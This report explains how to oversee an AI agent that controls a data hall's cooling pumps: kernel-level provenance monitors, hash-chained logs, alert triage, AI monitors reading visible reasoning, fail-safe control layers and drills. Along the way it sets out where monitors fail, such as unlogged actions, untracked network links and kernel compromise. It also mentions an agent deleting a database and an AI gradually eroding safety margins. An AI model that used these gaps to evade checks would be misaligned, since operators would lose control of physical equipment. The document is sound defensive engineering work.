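In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine read it. Langfuse, a tool that logs what an agent's own software reports, did not record the link between the agent and that program. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two types of processor. In a separate stress test, Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%. The 0.2% increase is smaller than the variation between runs,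 so the true slowdown on that machine could be close to zero.

All 120 runs repeated one prepared scenario, so they show that the monitor is consistent but not that it would follow every chain. The last rule can also create false links, because a parent may never use what its child produced. Agent-Warden does not follow network connections or some less common ways of using files, and a file can lose its mark when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

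For the data hall, the network is the more serious gap. The reader's findings go through the supervisor to the actuator, which has its own virtual machine and kernel, so a mark in the reader's kernel would not follow them. The supervisor should number each finding, and the gateway should log that number with any request based on that finding. An investigator could then trace a strange pump speed back to the file the reader had open.

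The two groups differ on how far to trust the kernel. Zheng and colleagues describe the points they monitor as tamper-proof, but Cui and colleagues say that eBPF is not an absolute security boundary, and they assume that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. The more cautious view suits the hall, so the supervisor should collect the kernel's records about every second, much as Airlock sends its own records to a ledger, and raise an alarm if the records stop arriving.

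### Logs that show tampering

Someone who breaks into the gateway may try to rewrite its log. A chain of hashes like Airlock's makes this detectable, and a toy version shows how. Let each entry be a number, and let

new hash = (3 × previous hash + entry) modulo 101

with a previous hash of 0 at the start.

| Event | Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump speed set to 70% | 70 | 0 + 70 = 70 | 70 |
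| Server 212 restarted | 212 | 210 + 212 = 422 | 18 |
| Pump speed set to 64% | 64 | 54 + 64 = 118 | 17 |

The gateway sends the latest hash, 17, to the recorder. If an intruder later changes server 212 to server 221, the second hash becomes 27 and the third becomes 44. The intruder can recalculate the whole chain to make the gateway's log consistent, but the recorder still holds 17, which is why the latest hash has to be stored elsewhere. If the gateway sent it only once an hour, an intruder could rewrite up to an hour of entries before anyone had a hash to compare them with.

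The toy formula is easy to cheat. Changing server 212 to server 313 leaves the hash at 18, because the two numbers differ by 101. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

No hash function can reveal an event that was never logged. Suppose a compromised gateway restarts server 212 without writing an entry. The log then contains only the two pump speeds, with hashes of 70 and 72, and the recorder also holds 72, so the hashes match. Finding the restart still requires comparing the log with the kernel's records and the power readings.

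The agent should not be able to write to any of these logs. The six agencies also recommend holding every request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. The data hall's gateway refuses all such requests.

### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions a day, counting every process, file and connection, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. That looks like a good monitor. Each day it correctly reports 9.5 harmful actions on average, and it raises

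0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

false alarms. Of about 1,009 alerts, 0.9% are real.

If an operator needs three minutes for each alert, a day's alerts take about 50 hours. Two operators on duty around the clock have 48 hours a day between them, and they also have to run the hall. They would soon start to dismiss alerts without reading them, as programmers do with permission prompts.

A more sensitive monitor would barely help. If it caught every harmful action, the share of real alerts would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%. The surest way to have fewer false alarms is to give the monitor fewer harmless actions to judge, and the hall can do that in stages. The numbers below are invented, but the proportions are plausible for an agent with a narrow job:

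| Stage | Actions to judge | Harmful ones among them | Alerts per day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for everything | 100,000 | 10 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| With narrow permissions | 20,000 | 6 | 206 | 2.8% |
| With a list of expected processes | 2,000 | 5 | 25 | 19% |
| With a second review of each alert | The 25 alerts | About 5 | 6 | 68% |

Narrow permissions reduce the number of actions that need individual checking. In this example, 80,000 actions only read measurements or approved manuals. If the part of the agent that reads them can't change anything or send anything out, the hall can record these actions without checking each one. Narrow permissions also mean that the gateway blocks four of the ten harmful actions outright.

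The next stage compares each action with a list of the programs that the agent's tools normally start, the parent processes that start them and the files they use. The data hall's agent has a handful of tools that do the same jobs every day, so its operators can write a fairly complete list, and anything outside it deserves attention. They would have to update the list whenever a tool changed. Zheng and colleagues doubt that fixed lists can work for agents, because an agent barred from one program will often use another to get the same result, but they have coding agents in mind, which may start almost any program.

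In the last stage, a slower reviewer with more context looks at each alert before an operator does. The table is based on the assumption that the reviewer passes on 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. At three minutes each, the six remaining alerts take less than 20 minutes a day.

This arrangement lets through about 1.7 of the 10 harmful actions. One matched the list, so nobody judged it, and the two reviews together miss about 0.7 more. In theory, the single monitor missed only 0.5, but its operators could not have read the alerts. The last row also assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both are AI models reading the same misleading text.

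An operator who inspected a random 100 of the 98,000 unjudged actions each day would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the action that matched the list. Random checks are more useful for finding an entry that should never have been on the list, because such an error affects many actions.

### Fixed rules and AI monitors

A fixed rule is fast and gives the same result every time, and its author can test it before the agent starts. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces such rules through eBPF and gives the agent the reason when it blocks an action, so that the agent can try an acceptable one. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, and it added 1.9% to 8.4% to the running time. On runs that involved a violation, it produced 2.0 to 3.2 times as many correct outcomes as the alternatives, which included prompt filters and pattern matching on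 tool calls. But ActPlane is designed to enforce only policies about single events or combinations of events, which make up 45% of the policies in its dataset, so the rest need another method.

An alternative is to learn what is normal and report departures from it. The six agencies accept either rules or behavioural baselines of this kind. Baselines need no list of forbidden actions, but many unusual events in a large data centre are harmless. In the biggest ones, according to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. An agent that responds properly to a failed pump will behave unusually, and an alert about it would distract the operators when they are busiest.

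An AI monitor can check whether a series of permitted steps makes sense for the task. For example, simple rules would allow an AI to read a supplier's manual and then lower a pump's speed, but an AI monitor might detect that the manual is for a different pump. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using one advanced AI to watch another as typical, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

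Fixed rules in the gateway already cover what the hall's owners can define in advance, so the hall needs an AI monitor mainly for the second review of alerts. The monitor may hold a request or alert an operator, but it should have no write access to the equipment, because a monitor that could command the pumps would itself need monitoring.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an AI monitor can read that text for signs of trouble. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, December 2026) found that the foundations of this kind of oversight, including visible reasoning, are weakening. The operators should therefore let the reasoning count against an action but never in its favour. A mention of a plan to avoid the gateway is enough to raise an alert, but an alert about a strange process stays open until someone has checked the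 process itself, even if the text looks innocent. The operators should also retest the monitor whenever they replace the agent's model, because a monitor that worked well on the old model may not work on the new one.

### Alerts against the clock

An alert prevents damage only if

detection time + decision time + response time < time until the damage is done

The right-hand side of this inequality varies enormously:

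| Event | Time until serious damage | What is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a database | Seconds (nine at PocketOS) | A block before the command runs |
| Loss of cooling at full load | About two minutes | An automatic response |
| Repeated restarts within the rate limit | 8 servers in ten minutes | An operator who responds within minutes |
| A slow rise in the alarm temperature | Days or weeks | A daily review of settings |

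For the first row, detection has to come before the action. *ContractWarden* (2026) uses a part of the kernel that can block an operation before it proceeds, and the data hall's gateway can do the same for commands to equipment. AgentSight's second model is too late for this because it reads the record after the events.

Pausing the agent at every alert would remove the decision time, but it works only if false alarms are rare. With 1,009 alerts a day, the agent would stop every 86 seconds. With 25, it would stop about once an hour, which is tolerable if the pauses are short. The gateway could instead hold only the suspicious request while the AI monitor reviews it. At 25 alerts a day and ten seconds per review, the holds would total about four minutes a day. Requests for more cooling should go ahead immediately if they are within the safe range, because delaying them may be more dangerous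 than allowing them.

A few events justify stopping the agent without a second review. They include an attempt to contact a pump directly, a break in the kernel's records, and a restart that appears in the power readings of several servers but not in the gateway's log. When one occurs, the supervisor should suspend the actuator and call the operators, who decide whether to close the room.

The operators should measure the alert time instead of assuming it. Once a month, at an hour the shift does not know in advance, a colleague can start a harmless program that is not on the list and time how long someone takes to respond. If the response takes six minutes, the operators cannot be relied on for any event in the first two rows.

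## What keeps the equipment safe when the AI fails or is stopped?

Suspending the agent prevents further commands but does not undo the last one. If the agent is suspended at night, the pump speed it last set can be safe until a large job starts in the morning and the water overheats. Something else has to control the pumps whenever the agent does not.

### A safe state for each system

In a safe state, the equipment does no harm, and it can reach that state without the agent. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, which has to keep working, such as emergency cooling. Active protection depends heavily on utilities, so HSE counts them as part of the protective system. In the data hall, these utilities include the batteries and cables that feed the pumps.

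| System | Is "off" safe? | Safe state without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling pumps | No, while the servers are on | Fast enough for full load, but slower if the pressure gets too high |
| Chillers | No, while the servers are on | Running, with the water cooled to 30 °C |
| Servers | Yes for the hardware, no for unsaved work | On while the water is cool enough, otherwise shut down |
| Power switches | Only on a circuit with a fault, such as a short circuit | As they are |
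| Network equipment | No, because operators need it to reach the other systems | The last settings that an operator approved |
| The agent's write access | Yes | Off |

If the agent fails or is stopped just after cutting the power to a pump, leaving the power switches as they are is wrong because the pump stays off. The power for the pumps, the chillers and their controllers should therefore not run through switches that the agent can operate. Many routers can apply a network change provisionally and reverse it unless someone confirms it within, say, ten minutes, so a change that locks the operators out is reversed automatically.

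### The layers beneath the agent

The pump controllers need their own fixed limits. For example, if the water leaves the servers at more than 42 °C, a controller can run its pump at full speed whatever command the gateway has sent. An interlock blocks a command that would create a hazard, such as stopping the last running pump. A trip acts when a measurement passes a limit, for example by shutting down the servers at 45 °C. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves, unless there is a good reason. With a self-resetting trip, the servers could repeatedly overheat, shut down, cool and restart.

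Controllers can fail too, so hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system. HSE's *Functional safety* describes the system's parts as sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and a device such as a valve that brings the plant to a safe state. IEC 61511 is the benchmark standard for the process industry, which includes chemical plants. Its approach also fits data halls, although it was not written for them. A data hall's safety system would have its own temperature sensor, a small controller with a fixed program, and a relay that cuts the servers' power.

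The safety system should share as little as possible with ordinary control. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) explains that separation reduces the failures that affect both systems and lets engineers change the ordinary controls without disturbing the safety system, which they change far less often. Designs range from complete separation to a single controller that does both jobs. Many plants now use separate controllers on a shared network, sometimes with one engineering workstation for both. Complete separation is better for the data hall because anyone who took over a shared workstation could attack both systems. It is also cheap because the hall's safety system is small.

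Separating the safety system from the control system makes it less likely that both fail together. For a control system that is not built as a safety system, HSE accepts no claim of a failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Suppose the control system fails at that rate and the safety system fails to act 1% of the time. If the two are independent, both fail together about once in 1,100 years. If one control failure in 20 also disables the safety system, perhaps because both use the same sensor, both fail together about once in 190 years.

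But a safety system cannot make up for an unreliable agent. After four weeks of perfect proposals, the agent's record is still consistent with an average of one bad command every nine days. If every bad command reached the safety system, and the safety system failed 1% of the time, there would be an accident about every two and a half years. The gateway and the local limits therefore have to stop nearly all bad commands before they reach the safety system.

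A watchdog is a timer that starts a fallback if a regular signal stops. In the data hall, the gateway could send the pump controllers a signal every second, and the controllers would switch to their own rules after three missed signals. Switching after a single missed signal would often be needless. If the network loses 0.1% of signals and the losses are independent, three in a row would be lost by chance about once in 32 years. In three seconds, the water warms by less than 0.15 °C even with the chillers stopped.

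The signal shows only that the gateway is running. The gateway could keep sending it even if the load reading had been frozen for an hour, so it should stop the signal when its measurements are out of date. *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024), from Phaidra, a company that sells AI control of cooling, describes a similar system that returns to local control if the connection fails, a sensor drifts or someone has set the limits incorrectly. In the data hall, an operator should have to confirm before the agent takes over again.

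The last layer is manual control, which includes a hand switch on each pump and the key switch at the control desk. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, and accepts a figure of one in a hundred only when exceptional care has been taken over alarms, instructions and training. Manual control is therefore more useful for a long outage than for an emergency that lasts two minutes.

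The agent must not be able to change any of these layers. Koelemij argues in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (2026) that AI should never be able to alter shutdown logic or trip settings, or bypass a safeguard. He also warns that an attacker could use the AI to make small changes that look reasonable one at a time but together use up the safety margin. A fixed limit helps prevent this because it stays the same when the settings change. But if a controller accepts changes to the limit over the network, the agent may be able to change it too. The hall's staff should have to open a locked cabinet to change a limit.

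### Google's cooling system

Google began with a 2016 pilot in which an AI system recommended cooling settings and people entered them. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Jim Gao, who led the project, recalls that it saved about 40% and that the operators got tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for instructions.

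In 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. The AI, which runs in the cloud, receives readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The AI discards combinations that it has little confidence in or that would break the operators' limits, then picks the one that should use the least energy. The data centre's local control system checks the choice against its own limits before applying it.

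Operators could end AI control at any time, and the ordinary on-site rules then took over. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Google also made these transfers gradual. A pump that jumps from 40% to full speed, for example, can send a surge of pressure through the pipes.

At launch, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before AI control, and about 30% less after nine months. Google had deliberately restricted it to a narrow range of settings, which reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system broke a limit or handed back control, so its energy savings are better supported than its safety.

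A 30% saving on cooling is also much less than 30% of a site's electricity. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used on average 0.09 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every unit used by computers, or about 8% of the total. Even if all of that went on cooling, a further 30% cut would save only 2.5% of the site's electricity.

### From two buildings to a fleet

Google and DeepMind next tested a similar method in other people's buildings, for three months each at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). Control alternated daily between the AI and the buildings' usual rules. Under the AI, the cooling systems used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex.

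The AI learned from past readings to predict temperatures and other measurements. For each possible action it produced a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ, and it rejected the action unless

μ + ασ ≤ u

where u is the limit and α sets how cautious the AI is. Suppose it expects the data hall's water to leave at 44 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.8 °C. If α is 2, the cautious estimate is 45.6 °C, which is over the 45 °C limit, so the AI rejects the action. This protects the equipment only if the predictions are good, and Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted over time. The building's own control system therefore checked each action and could change it.

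The limits were also hard to write down, because building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list every rule in advance. The AI at the two sites had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, which together sometimes left it no permitted action. The data hall's owners should expect their first list of limits to have gaps and contradictions.

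*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these tests as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. In March, Phaidra (2026), which Gao co-founded, announced that a larger deployment was under way, extending direct AI control of cooling throughout the liquid-cooled fleet of the cloud company CoreWeave. Conventional controllers wait until the coolant warms up, which Phaidra says delays their response by three to five minutes. Its AI monitors the racks' power use instead and responds in under ten seconds. In live tests, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%.

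Phaidra compared its AI with controllers that react to temperature. A fixed rule that also used the racks' power might achieve much of the same improvement. The data hall already has such a rule, which sets the lowest safe pump speed at P / 628. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

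These systems choose numbers from a defined range, and a program can test every option against the limits before the system acts. The data hall's agent is built on a language model, which writes commands and reads text from strangers, so years of safe cooling by Google's system would be only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

### Advice or direct control?

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), nine agencies from seven countries advise organisations to limit AI's active control of physical equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

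The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Organisations should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be to trigger that switch. The agencies prefer designs that limit the AI's access to the plant by sending data out to it without giving it a permanent connection back in. Buyers should insist on being able to switch off AI features in equipment. Before choosing AI, they should ask whether an established technique would do the job.

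The principles warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Training should therefore include checking the AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or the operator's own senses. In the data hall, an operator could touch a pump to feel whether it is running.

If the AI can only give advice, a person stands between its mistakes and the equipment. Koelemij thinks this matters more than how capable the AI is, though he points out that bad advice can still lead a person to do something dangerous. The protection also weakens if operators approve whatever the AI suggests. Relying on advice can be impractical, because Google's operators found even good advice a burden and no person can enter a new pump speed every ten seconds.

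Whether the agent controls equipment directly or only advises an operator can depend on how much time a decision allows. The agent can control pump speed directly, because the underlying limits are simple and errors are easy to reverse. It should only advise on which chillers to run over the coming weeks, since an operator has plenty of time to consider that. Luo and colleagues also did not let their AI control the order in which chillers start, because the order's effects took weeks to appear. The agencies would probably still object to direct control of the pumps, and their objection is strongest for a hall where a simple rule saves nearly as much energy as the agent.

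### Restoring data and settings

The layers beneath the agent protect equipment but not data. The agencies advise keeping a record of a known good state, so that operators can tell when to restore a system from a backup. The backups have to survive whatever damaged the original, and those at PocketOS seem not to have.

The data hall's backup server should have its own administrator accounts and fetch the data itself, with read-only access. No machine in the hall then needs a credential that can change a backup. The storage should also block deletion of each copy for a fixed time, even by an administrator. If that time is 14 days and the agent has been corrupting a database for 30 days, every remaining copy may be corrupt, so 90 days would be safer. Moving the storage system's clock forward may end the period early, so the agent must have no access to the server that sets the time.

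The hall also needs a history of its settings, including pump limits, network routes and the gateway's rules, that records who made each change and why. Operators can then reverse one bad change without restoring a whole machine. Before they restore an old setting, they should check that it suits the current equipment, because a minimum pump speed set in March may be too low for servers installed in May.

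A restore test shows whether a backup works and how long it takes to use. Copying 20 terabytes over a link of one gigabit per second takes

20 × 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 160,000 seconds

or about 44 hours. The staff should find this out during a test, when they can still buy a faster link or decide which data to restore first. They should restore to a spare machine and have someone who uses the data check it, since a file can copy perfectly and still be useless.

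### A cooling failure at 3 a.m.

If the mains power fails with the servers at full load, batteries can keep the servers and pumps running while the chillers stop. According to Mission Critical's *Maintaining cooling in a hot crisis*, a data centre with 5 kW of servers per cabinet then overheats and shuts down within three minutes, and one with 10 kW does so in less than a minute. The article is old and concerns air-cooled halls. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, modelled a modern chilled-water system. Without battery power for the cooling equipment or a store of cold water, the system passed its temperature limits within seconds.

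The data hall has two tonnes of water in its loop. If half of it is on the way from the chillers to the servers, the pumps deliver cold water for another 100 seconds at full speed. After that, water arrives that the chillers have not cooled. It enters the servers at 39.5 °C and leaves at about 49 °C. According to Mission Critical's *Study examines impact of power outages on data centers*, full cooling typically takes two to three minutes to return, which is too late. The hall therefore has to reduce the heat:

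| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00:00 | The mains fails and the chillers stop | Batteries supply the servers and pumps |
| 03:00:03 | A network switch has restarted, so the gateway's signal is missing | The pump controllers take over and go to full speed |
| 03:00:30 | The chillers are still off | A local controller pauses less urgent jobs and halves the load |
| 03:01:40 | Uncooled water reaches the servers and leaves at about 44 °C | None needed |
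| 03:03:20 | The last moment for the chillers to return | If they have not, the servers save their work and shut down |
| 03:05:00 | Water that has passed through the servers twice since the failure would leave at about 49 °C | The safety system cuts the power to any server still on |

The chillers have to restart 100 seconds before the servers would be in danger, because the water they cool takes that long to reach the servers. They may also fail again. Wild describes chillers in Sydney that restarted but shut down within minutes because the returning water was so hot. The jobs should stay paused until the chillers have run steadily for a while.

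A water tank would give the hall more time. If it held two tonnes of water at 30 °C and stored the warm water returning from the servers, it could supply them with cooling water for 200 seconds at full load. In Wild's model, stored cold water helped more than battery power for the pumps and fans.

The agent has no part in this timetable, but its earlier decisions could affect the outcome. Warmer cooling water saves energy, and Phaidra presents it as a benefit of AI control. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, lists it among the trends that may make a data centre heat up faster after a failure. If the agent had raised the supply temperature from 30 to 33 °C, the uncooled water would leave the servers at about 47 °C even with half the load. The local controllers should therefore cap the supply temperature low enough to leave time to respond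 to a failure.

The operators have about three minutes to notice the problem, confirm that the pumps are at full speed and see whether the chillers are restarting. None of the automatic steps depends on them. Their main work afterwards is to find out why the chillers stopped and decide which jobs to resume.

### Drills

The timetable is only a calculation until the operators have tried it. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* argues for testing deliberately whether people can take over from an AI. Its examples include a chemical plant where an AI ran some units for 35 days while separate safety systems still handled emergency shutdowns. The data hall's drills could be:

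| Drill | How often | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Block the gateway's signal to the pumps | Monthly | Seconds until the controllers take over |
| Warm the safety system's sensor in a water bath | Monthly | The temperature at which the relay acts |
| Show the operators a false temperature | Every three months | Time until someone checks another instrument |
| Restore a database and the gateway's settings | Every three months | Hours taken and data missing |
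| Stop the chillers at night, with most jobs moved elsewhere | Twice a year | Water temperatures and each response time |
| Run the hall without the agent | One day a week | Energy used and problems the operators had to solve |

Staff test the sensor often because a safety system can stay broken for months without anyone noticing. If a hidden fault develops λ times a year on average and tests are T years apart, the system is out of order about λT / 2 of the time. With one fault every 20 years, that is 2.5% with yearly tests and 0.2% with monthly ones. For each test, staff should move the jobs off a rack and let the relay cut the rack's power, because a test that stops short of the relay would not reveal a stuck relay.

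During the weekly day without the agent, the local rules control the pumps and the operators make any other changes themselves. The operators should also run one pump by hand for an hour. The day of the week should change so that every shift gets practice. Comparing that day with the others also shows whether the agent is worth having, much as Luo and colleagues compared their AI with the usual rules on alternate days. If the agent saves 10% of the cooling energy, switching it off one day in seven gives up about 1.4 percentage points. If the operators have to turn the agent back on before the day is over, the owners should improve the local rules or the training before letting it control anything more.
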